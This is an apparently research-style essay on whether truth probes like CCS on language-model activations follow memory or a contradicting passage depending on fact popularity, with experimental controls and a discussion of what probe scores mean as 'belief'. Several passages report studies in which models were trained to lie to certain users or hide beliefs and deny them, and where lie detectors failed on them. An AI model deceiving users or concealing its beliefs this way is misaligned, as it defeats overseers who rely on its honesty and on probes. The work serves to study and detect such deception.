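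The contradicting passage lowers the score for obscure facts by 40 points more than for popular ones. Comparing only the results with the passage would give a gap of 55 points, but 15 of those points are there without a passage.

Part of the 40-point difference could come from the percentage scale, because the same change in log-odds moves a readout by fewer points when it starts near 100%. For popular facts, the drop from 95% to 85% is a fall of 1.21 in log-odds. The same fall would take obscure facts from 80% to 54%, a drop of 26 points. So about 16 of the 40 points would appear even if the passage moved both groups equally in log-odds. The actual fall for obscure facts is 2.23, which leaves an interaction of 1.02 in log-odds.

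A popularity split requires both an interaction and, after the contradicting passage, agreement above 50% for popular facts and below 50% for obscure ones, as in the table. If agreement fell from 95% to 90% for popular facts and from 80% to 60% for obscure ones, the interaction would be 15 points, but the readout would still mostly follow memory in both groups.

To separate popularity from confidence, the experimenter can fit a regression to the results for individual facts:

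log-odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁P + β₂C + β₃X + β₄PX + β₅CX

P is popularity, C is prior confidence, and X is 1 after a contradicting passage and 0 without one. β₄ measures how much popularity protects a fact at a given level of confidence, and β₅ measures how much confidence protects it at a given popularity. The regression should account for the correlation between results for the same question, as Jeripity Venkata's did.

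With 200 facts in each group, the 40-point interaction would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. That margin covers only the variation from the choice of facts. CCS can also find different directions from different random starts. The experimenter should therefore run it many times and report every run, because an average agreement of 50% could mean that half the runs follow memory and half follow the passage.

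### Why agreeing passages can't show what a probe reads

When Curie's biography names Warsaw as her birthplace, every claim gets the same label whether it is judged by the model's memory or by the passage, so fitting a probe to either set of labels produces the same probe. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't find the prescribed answer by predicting a particular letter.

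| | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally asks | 1 | 1 |
| Rival asks | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the two columns always match. For rivals, they never do. A probe fitted only on allies must therefore have two AUROCs on rivals that sum to exactly one:

AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival in the test. At the last layer, probes fitted on allies then scored an average of 0.006 for the secret bit on rivals, which means they ranked the rival cases almost perfectly in reverse. The bit could still be read from the same activations, because probes fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000.

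In this game, agreeing passages correspond to allies and contradicting passages correspond to rivals. If a probe fitted on agreeing passages scores 0.2 for the memory answer after contradicting passages, it scores 0.8 for the context answer.

When two labels match on every training example, a probe could learn to follow either one. Two other models in Jayabahu's experiments gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and there the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit. Finding out which label a particular probe follows requires testing it on cases where the labels differ.

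The game is also much simpler than a conflict between memory and a passage. The probes needed labels, and those fitted on both kinds of user had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. The prompt stated the bit, so the probes may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe fitted on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000 in later layers. But no model in that version lied to rivals reliably. Curie's birthplace would be harder still in one respect, because the memory answer comes from the weights rather than the prompt.

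Agreeing passages may also reduce the model's use of memory. Brink and colleagues fitted probes to detect whether an answer came from memory or from a passage. When either source could supply the answer, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. A readout fitted on agreeing passages might therefore be trained on a weaker memory signal than the model produces without a passage.

CCS uses no labels, so adding contradicting passages can't specify which source the readout should follow, but it can change which feature varies most. In the earlier example of an additive readout (memory strengths of 5 for Curie and 1 for Durrow, passage strength of 3), fitting the main-axis method on agreeing passages produced a split. With an equal mix of agreeing and contradicting passages, the two signals are no longer correlated, and the main axis depends on memory alone, so the readout follows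 memory for both subjects. If the passage strength were 4, the main axis would depend on the passage alone, and the readout would follow the passage for both subjects. On this account, a mix removes the split but doesn't determine which source the readout follows.

Keeping only known facts also creates perfect aliasing, because the memory answer is then always correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement by asking four models whether their answers were right. Lu fitted directions on correctness labels in one domain, either maths or films, and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, the directions tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

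A readout that marks "Warsaw" as true could be following either what the model believes or what is correct. To help separate the two, the experiment could include a small extra set of questions that the model consistently answers wrongly from memory, each paired with an accurate passage.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The experimenter should fit one probe on equal numbers of popular and obscure facts, freeze it, and apply it to both groups. A popularity split is a property of a single readout, so only this shared probe can show it. Separate probes for the two groups can then help explain the result, but they might differ only because of how they were fitted.

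Jayabahu found a large difference of this kind by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions for dealing with rivals. Separate probes fitted on allies under each of 14 instructions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, fitted under the remaining instruction and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same 14. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on new ally cases, but on the same rival cases the separate probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

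A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. Jayabahu took probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts where the model had to infer it. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A poor result from a frozen probe may mean the information has moved to another direction.

In the example with memory and passage signals, refitting could create an apparent split. With equal numbers of agreeing and contradicting passages, a main-axis readout fitted on popular and obscure facts together follows memory on both. A readout refitted only on popular facts also follows memory, because memory is the stronger signal there (5 against 3). One refitted only on obscure facts follows the passage, which is stronger there (3 against 1). The two refitted readouts would then differ as a popularity split predicts, although no single readout follows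 memory on popular facts and the passage on obscure ones.

Dies and colleagues refitted their probes for every condition. This suited their question about relabelling, but it would not show whether one fixed boundary classifies statements about familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently.

Freezing a CCS probe also means freezing the average "Yes" and "No" activations that the method subtracts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* follows the usual practice of normalising the test data separately. If the experimenter normalised each popularity group separately, the readout would partly adapt to each group, even with fixed weights.

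### Fixing the sign and other controls

The frozen probe has to have the same sign for both groups. If the experimenter instead chose whichever sign agreed better with memory in each group, agreement for obscure facts after a contradicting passage would rise from 30% to 70% in the invented results above, and the split would disappear.

The experimenter can fix the sign using a few labelled examples of agreeing passages from both groups. These examples don't favour memory or the passage, because "Warsaw" is the right answer according to both. The experimenter should use the same examples to set the sign of each refitted probe separately. If a probe scores near chance on them, its sign is uncertain and the experimenter should report that.

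The false answers should be equally well known and equally plausible for popular and obscure subjects. One way is to use the same cities for both groups, so that Lisbon, for example, replaces the real birthplace equally often in each. Experimenters can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the false answers without a passage. For either group, a city that didn't exist when the subject was born would be a poor choice.

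The contradicting passage also shouldn't contain the memory answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested models on accurate documents that contradicted their wrong memory answers. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B kept its memory answer only 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added that answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", the rate rose to 12.0%. A biography that moves Curie's birth to Lisbon but later mentions a school in Warsaw could have a similar effect. Longer biographies of famous people have more places where such a mention could remain.

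Differences in writing style are another risk. Brink and colleagues found that classifiers given only the passage text could partly predict whether the model had to use memory or the passage, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.67. Passages about known entities used more general vocabulary, such as the names of countries. Writing all the biographies from one template would reduce this risk. A text-only classifier should then be unable to tell the popular group from the obscure one without the names.

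Both groups should also have the same mix of question types. If most of the popular facts were birthplaces and most of the obscure ones were film directors, a difference between the groups might come from the type of question rather than the popularity of the facts. Both groups should get the same instructions too, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that asking the model to assess truth changed how well probes that were fitted on arithmetic worked on factual statements. Since answers depend heavily on wording, the experimenter should repeat the test with several wordings and report the result for each.

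Choosing the layer after seeing the results could create or hide a split. In the cases where Jayabahu plotted every layer, each probe that scored near zero at the last layer had scored 1.000 at an earlier one. Lu avoided this choice by averaging results over the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model. An experimenter could fix a similar range in advance and still publish results for every layer.

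Readout probabilities may also change because a passage spreads the activations out. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that its measure of separation between true and false activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B rose by an average of 34% with agreeing passages and 20% with contradicting ones. A passage could therefore make the readout more confident without changing its verdict. Counting verdicts avoids most of this problem. To compare probabilities, the experimenter could first rescale the probes so that their outputs vary equally when there is no passage, as Schouten and colleagues did.

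### Normalising activations within clusters

Cluster normalisation might prevent some kinds of popularity split. It normalises the "Yes" and "No" versions separately within each group of similar contrast pairs, which removes features that combine a property of the group with the final word, such as "Banana" with "positive".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the film-review tests on Mistral-7B with random words or Alice's opinion added. The table gives accuracy on the reviews.

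| Method | Random words: ordinary | Random words: cluster | Alice's opinion: ordinary | Alice's opinion: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Main axis | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Logistic regression (with labels) | 94% | – | 85% | – |

The method made almost no difference when the researchers changed the instructions, for example by attributing the answers to a careful professor. They say the method can't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. A passage's claim about Curie may cause the same problem, because the model can represent what the passage says without accepting it.

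The same researchers couldn't reproduce the split between companies and other topics that Farquhar and colleagues found with CCS. Accuracy was high on three other models with either kind of normalisation. A popularity split may likewise appear in only some models.

The experimenter could apply the method to popularity by normalising within the popular and obscure groups directly, instead of relying on a clustering algorithm to find them. This would remove a readout that simply combines fame with "Yes". Subtracting each group's average memory strength would also prevent the false split that can appear when every question names the memory answer.

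Cluster normalisation wouldn't necessarily stop a readout from adding memory and passage signals. If normalisation makes the two signals equally large within each group, a readout fitted on agreeing passages would give them equal weight. If that readout were then applied to the original strengths after a contradicting passage, it would still split, scoring 5 − 3 = +2 for Curie and 1 − 3 = −2 for Durrow. Cluster normalisation may therefore be more useful for finding the cause of a split than for removing it. If a split disappears after normalisation within each group, fame or group averages probably caused it.

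### What each cause predicts

The next table compares the candidate causes, with familiarity divided into its two versions. It assumes the experimenter fits the probes on agreeing passages, tests them on contradicting ones, and asks about both answers. Group sizes are equal except in the last row.

| Cause | Frozen probe | Refitted probes | Items where readout and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
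| Adding memory and passage signals | Splits by strength of memory | Split more strongly | At middling strengths of memory, mostly in one direction |
| Reading the coming answer | Splits only if the answers split | Much the same as the frozen probe | Few, with no clear pattern |
| Familiarity: associations | Splits, and prefers Paris to an unrelated city for Curie | Also split | Readout favours the answer more closely associated with the subject |
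| Familiarity: fame alone | Marks both cities true for one group and both false for the other | Pattern disappears | Unrelated to what the passage states |
| Fit dominated by the larger group | Unreliable for the smaller group | Work for both groups | Mostly in the smaller group |

The prediction for the additive readout holds because the model and the readout switch from context to memory at different memory strengths. In the example fitted on agreeing passages, the readout follows memory when memory strength is above 2.4. If the model gives its memory answer only above 4, then between 2.4 and 4 the readout favours memory while the model repeats the passage.

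The additive and association accounts make similar predictions, so the experimenter needs a third city, such as Paris for Curie, to tell them apart. A readout that adds memory and passage signals about her birthplace should not score Paris higher than an unrelated city.

Researchers can test whether the readout tracks the coming answer by telling the model to use only the document. Jeripity Venkata's models nearly always followed the document under this instruction, so a readout of the coming answer should follow the passage for both groups. If the frozen probe's readouts still differ between the groups, they probably don't track the coming answer, provided that the probe still works on agreeing passages with the same instruction.

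To test the last explanation, that the larger group dominates the fit, the experimenter can fit one probe mostly on popular facts and another mostly on obscure ones. If the explanation is right, each probe should be unreliable on the kind of fact it was fitted on less. An additive readout can also change with the mix of facts, but its errors should consistently favour either memory or the passage, whereas a probe dominated by the larger group should show no consistent preference on the smaller one.

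The regression helps separate popularity from memory strength. If popularity alone drives the readout, it should matter even among facts the model holds with equal confidence. If the readout sums memory and passage signals, confidence should account for most of the effect, although popularity might still matter if the confidence measure misses part of a memory's strength. Several causes could also operate in the same model, so the results may not match any single row of the table.

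## What would a popularity split mean for reading a probe as the model's knowledge?

If a probe splits by popularity, we can't treat its score as a record of what the model knows. For Curie, the score would reflect the model's memory, but for Durrow it would reflect the biography in the prompt. Both verdicts might still be reasonable if the model has good grounds for trusting a biography over a faint memory, but current evidence suggests models don't judge passages well enough for us to assume it does.

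An average can hide the split completely. Suppose that 60% of the items in a test concern popular subjects. After contradicting passages, the readout matches memory on 90% of those items but on only 25% of the rest. The pooled figure is

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 25% = 64%

A weak probe that matched memory on 64% of every kind of item would get the same result. A researcher might therefore try another layer or collect more data, even though the readout is fairly consistent within each group and follows a different source in each.

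The pooled figure also depends on the mix of subjects. If 90% of the items were popular, the figure would be 83.5% and the probe would look good. If only 10% were popular, the figure would be 31.5%, and a researcher might assume the probe's sign was wrong and reverse it. The readout would then mostly follow the passage for Curie and memory for Durrow.

### A sensible belief

Someone who is sure that Curie was born in Warsaw should ignore a biography that says Lisbon, but someone who only vaguely associates Durrow with Ghent should probably believe a decent biography that gives Porto as the birthplace. A split readout might be tracking this kind of belief, the model's best estimate after reading the passage.

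Let r be the probability that the memory answer is right and π the probability that a passage of this kind is right. If the two sources err independently and now disagree, the odds that memory is right and the passage wrong, rather than the reverse, are

[r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The best estimate favours memory whenever r is greater than π. If r is 0.99 for Curie and 0.60 for Durrow, a split is correct when passages are right between 60% and 99% of the time. If they are less reliable than that, the model should keep both memory answers, and if they are more reliable, it should give up both. (In the updating model with only two possible answers, this means setting W to ln(π/(1 − π)).)

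The model therefore has to be calibrated about its own memory. This makes a split harder to defend on carefully chosen known facts than on ordinary PopQA questions. Suppose a model answers Ghent however the question is worded, and answers that consistent are right 97% of the time. It should switch to Porto, the answer in the passage, only if passages like that one are right more than 97% of the time.

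How much the model relies on a passage also has to roughly match how reliable the passage is. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, using workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. They varied how one source presented its estimate. In one version, the source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400.

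When the source disagreed with the other three, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed that source's claim alone. They were worse at spotting some other flaws. Telling them exactly which checks to perform didn't help them distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones, because the models that became more sceptical of the impossible ones also became more sceptical of the valid ones.

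Activations showed a similar loss. Pradhan and Goley fitted probes on one subject area to detect whether the statistics were valid, then tested them on another. When the statistics appeared in isolation, the probes separated valid from impossible ones with scores of 0.87 and 0.88 in the two models tested, where 0.5 is chance. In the threads, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

Models do respond to some reasonable signs of reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation. Most models favoured information from government agencies and newspapers over information from individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

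The form of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. *Same Answer, Different Future* reports how much new evidence it took to shift nine models' estimates about a coin. Across the models, 64 earlier tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed every result, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. An ideal reasoner would weigh them as 64 in both cases. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for either form.

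None of these experiments tested passages that conflict with a remembered fact, but a model that weighs evidence this unevenly probably isn't well calibrated in how much it relies on biographies. If most passages are accurate, a crude habit of accepting those about obscure subjects could still produce good answers. The popularity split would then be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model judges passages carefully.

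Even if the model held a sensible degree of belief, CCS wouldn't measure it, so a CCS score of 0.99 for Porto doesn't mean that the model is 99% sure. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the confidence term in the CCS loss pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, whatever the model's actual uncertainty.

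### The answer the model is about to give

A simpler possibility is that the readout tracks the answer the model is about to give, and splits by popularity because the model's answers do. In that case, we would learn nothing from the probe that we couldn't learn by asking the model. We could ask without the passage to get its answer from memory, or with the passage to get its answer after reading.

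Burns and colleagues found CCS slightly more accurate than asking the model, which suggested that CCS could sometimes find a truth the model didn't output. That comparison used models released in 2022 or earlier, and asking seems to work better with more capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number could account for a model's responses to many prompts about the same uncertain event. The events were whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher on average.

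For each of 500 cases per domain, they used 16 prompts that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They fitted a number z between 0 and 1 to each case and treated it as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, their equation was

logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the log-odds of z, and a and b describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. In the most capable models, the z inferred from one set of responses ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of z. Less capable models were much less predictable, which fits the poor results for stated confidence in small Qwen models.

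Asking a capable model for a probability may reveal most of what drives its decisions, at least when it has no incentive to hide information. A truth readout would be most valuable when a model is hiding something, but a readout that only predicts the model's answer would fail in that case. The role-play and false-fact experiments show that some readouts can differ from a model's answers, but those experiments didn't test CCS.

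### No single property

A high probe score could also reflect memory for one item, the passage for another and some unrelated feature for a third. "What the model believes" would then mean different things for different items, even if the probe's overall accuracy were respectable.

Theorems by Farquhar and colleagues show that logical consistency can't rule this out. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples of other properties that would satisfy the consistency condition, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". A probe that tracked the second property would score Warsaw as true for Curie, but neither Ghent nor Porto as true for Durrow. If the researcher asked only about the memory answers, this would look like a popularity split, even though it isn't one.

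In their own test, Levinstein and Herrmann fitted CCS to simple statements and their negations, using a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Only about half of each kind of statement were true, yet at the last layer the probe gave plain statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Marks and Tegmark got better results with similar pairs and later models, so this failure isn't inevitable, but a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs.

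In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four requirements for a belief. The table applies them to a split readout.

| Requirement | Meaning | Would a split readout meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right on settled claims the model should know | Yes, if no passage contradicts them |
| Coherence | Consistent across negations, rewordings and combinations of claims | Possibly, since it can favour one answer per subject |
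| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subject areas | Unclear |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Unknown without changing the activations |

Uniformity is the hardest requirement to judge. Herrmann and Levinstein say that reversing the truth direction for some subject matter would count as a different way of decoding. A split readout seems to have this problem, because a high score means "matches memory" for Curie and "matches the passage" for Durrow. But if the readout always favours the better-supported answer, a high score means the same thing for both, and the readout is uniform. We therefore can't use the requirement to choose between these interpretations until we know what rule the readout follows.

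A model can meet these requirements to varying degrees. Dies and colleagues found that their models' measured beliefs seldom obeyed the laws of probability exactly but usually needed only modest adjustments to do so. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how beliefs should change as a model reads a prompt, including whether a biography should change what the model believes about Durrow.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on in a particular context, whether or not one believes it. A model might accept Porto while answering questions about the biography but still believe Ghent. Acceptance can also be accurate, fairly coherent and used in producing answers, so it could meet much the same requirements as belief.

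Friedman and Duede add that beliefs may be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. They want researchers to study behaviour across many situations, changing the evidence in some and the practical stakes in others. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, and prefer to use researchers' access to the models' internals. Interpreting a popularity split seems to require both kinds of evidence, because the probe can't distinguish accepting Porto from believing it, and behaviour doesn't show what the probe is measuring.

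Interpreting a split also depends on whose belief the readout is supposed to report. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred changed as models reasoned before answering. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish a model's beliefs in a particular conversation from those of the underlying model. The underlying model might believe the answer is Ghent, while the same model with the biography in its prompt believes it is Porto. A split readout could accurately report what the model believes with that prompt but be misleading about what the underlying model believes.

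### When is "belief" the right word?

Work on implanted facts suggests that repeating a passage isn't enough to show that a model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They counted a belief as deep if the model applied it to related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a genuine fact.

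One method put the most convincing of 20 prompts before the questions. The model often used the false claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it, and its internal representation of the claim differed from those of real facts. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents worked much better, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

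A single biography of Durrow resembles the prompt much more than the fine-tuning. So if a readout scores Porto as true, the model may be using the claim only temporarily. But Slocum and colleagues varied how plausible the claims were, not how popular their subjects were. A prompt might change beliefs more deeply when the model's competing memory is weak.

Even fine-tuned models could be inconsistent. The one that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. This resembles the fragmented belief that Friedman and Duede describe, and a single score wouldn't capture it.

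Testing a belief readout also requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for it in the reasoning models write before answering. They trained 13 test models to hide something. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and it used feminine word forms in a French translation. When the user asked directly, it denied having any information about their gender.

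Two activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities had median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 (0.5 is chance) when prompts told ordinary models to lie. On the trained models, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in it.

Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only beliefs that some method can detect. The same applies to Durrow. If the only evidence that the model still believes the answer is Ghent is its closed-book answer, a readout that disagrees with that answer after the model reads the biography could either be wrong or reflect a real change of belief.

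### Validating on facts people can check

A split would make validation misleading because the easiest facts to check are often about popular subjects. Suppose an overseer tests the readout from the pooled example on false biographies of famous people. The readout matches the model's memory 90% of the time, so the overseer approves it for checking documents about obscure subjects. When those documents are false, the readout matches them 75% of the time, while appearing to provide an independent check.

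The cost can be large. Suppose that 80% of documents are correct and that the readout agrees with 95% of the correct ones. It also agrees with 10% of false documents about popular subjects and 75% of false ones about obscure subjects. If we know only that the readout agrees with a document, the probability that the document is correct is

| | Before using the readout | After the readout agrees |
|---|---|---|
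| Popular subject | 80% | 97% |
| Obscure subject | 80% | 84% |

An overseer who relied on validation with popular subjects would read the second case as 97% too.

Testing a probe on more topics won't necessarily reveal a popularity split. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a probe fitted on, say, ecology should also work on geography. A probe that behaves differently on well-known and obscure facts could pass that test if the questions in both fields were about well-known things. The test set has to vary popularity as well as topic, and include passages that contradict the model's memory.

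Researchers can do this for ordinary facts, because PopQA already has labelled answers for thousands of obscure subjects. It is harder for claims that nobody can settle, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example of whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Experts disagree about the answer, so we can't use the question to measure accuracy. The question is well known, though, and the model has probably read a great deal about it. Popularity is therefore only a rough guide to how a readout will behave on the claims that are hardest to check, and a readout that works on both famous and obscure facts could still fail on them.

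How much this matters depends on what the overseer needs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. A split readout might satisfy the weak hope if it prompted people to investigate suspicious cases. It couldn't satisfy the strong hope for obscure subjects, because its agreement with a document would be poor evidence of what the model believes.

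### When following the passage is right

Following the passage is often the better choice. If a well-known company appoints a new chief executive after a model's training data ends, the model may still be confident in the old name. A recent article that correctly gives the new name would then contradict the model's memory. A readout that follows memory for popular subjects would score the new name as false, so in this case the split would cause errors about famous subjects rather than obscure ones.

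The model may also never have learned the fact, as with most of the least popular PopQA questions that Mallen and colleagues tested. If passages about the subjects of those questions were right 80% of the time, a readout that always followed memory would be a very poor guide to the truth.

Someone who wants the right answer should therefore often prefer a readout that follows the passage over the model's memory, but an auditor who wants to know what the model learned in training should not. A single score can't serve both people when the two sources disagree, and calling it "the model's knowledge" obscures which purpose it serves.

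### Reporting both answers

One solution is to keep both answers and state how much to trust the passage. *Don't Pick a Winner*, from October 2026, proposes this for systems that answer questions using retrieved text. It shows that the expected score of any fixed rule for choosing between memory and passage is a straight line:

S(π) = π × S(right passages) + (1 − π) × S(wrong passages)

Suppose we score a rule by counting correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, and it scores 70 when passages are right and −65 when they are wrong. It averages 56.5 if 90% of passages are right but −38 if only 20% are. A rule that mostly follows memory is instead weak when most passages are right. A system given π, the share of passages that are right, can adjust its behaviour and so do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of π.

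The proposed system has the model write notes on what it knows about the facts in the passage. The model does this six times, on the assumption that it will repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. A small trained network gives each note a confidence, and the model then reports one answer from the passage and one from its own knowledge. A final step adjusts the probability of the passage's answer to the stated π, and gives an answer only if its probability is above 0.5.

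If the passage's answer for Durrow has a probability of 0.70 when half of passages are right, its odds are 2.33. If only 20% are right, the odds fall by a factor of four to 0.58, which is a probability of 0.37, and the system no longer gives that answer. If 80% are right, the probability rises to 0.90. The report would still show both Ghent and Porto, so a reader could disagree with the choice of π.

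When Qwen3.5-35B read a wrong passage about a question it could answer alone, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time without the notes and 67.0% of the time with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the notes raised the rate from 12.0% to 32.2%. With π set correctly, the full system beat the best existing method at every mix of right and wrong passages, by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared where the model didn't know the answer, so the method wouldn't help much with a subject the model had barely encountered.

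In the same experiments, the size of a disagreement was a poor guide to which source was right. AdaCAD gives a passage more influence when it changes the model's predictions more. Its average weight for wrong passages was 0.375 when Llama knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't. On the questions Llama knew, wrong passages led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with ordinary reading. Similarly, a large change in a truth readout after a biography would show that the biography had an effect, but not whether it was accurate.

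The equivalent for a truth readout would be to report the scores with and without the passage, along with an explicit estimate of the passage's reliability. That estimate may need to differ between groups, since biographies of obscure people could contain more errors than those of famous ones. The score without the passage matters most when the model might be hiding knowledge, because it could also leave that knowledge out of its notes. But the lie-detection results suggest that a readout validated on ordinary facts may not work on such a model.
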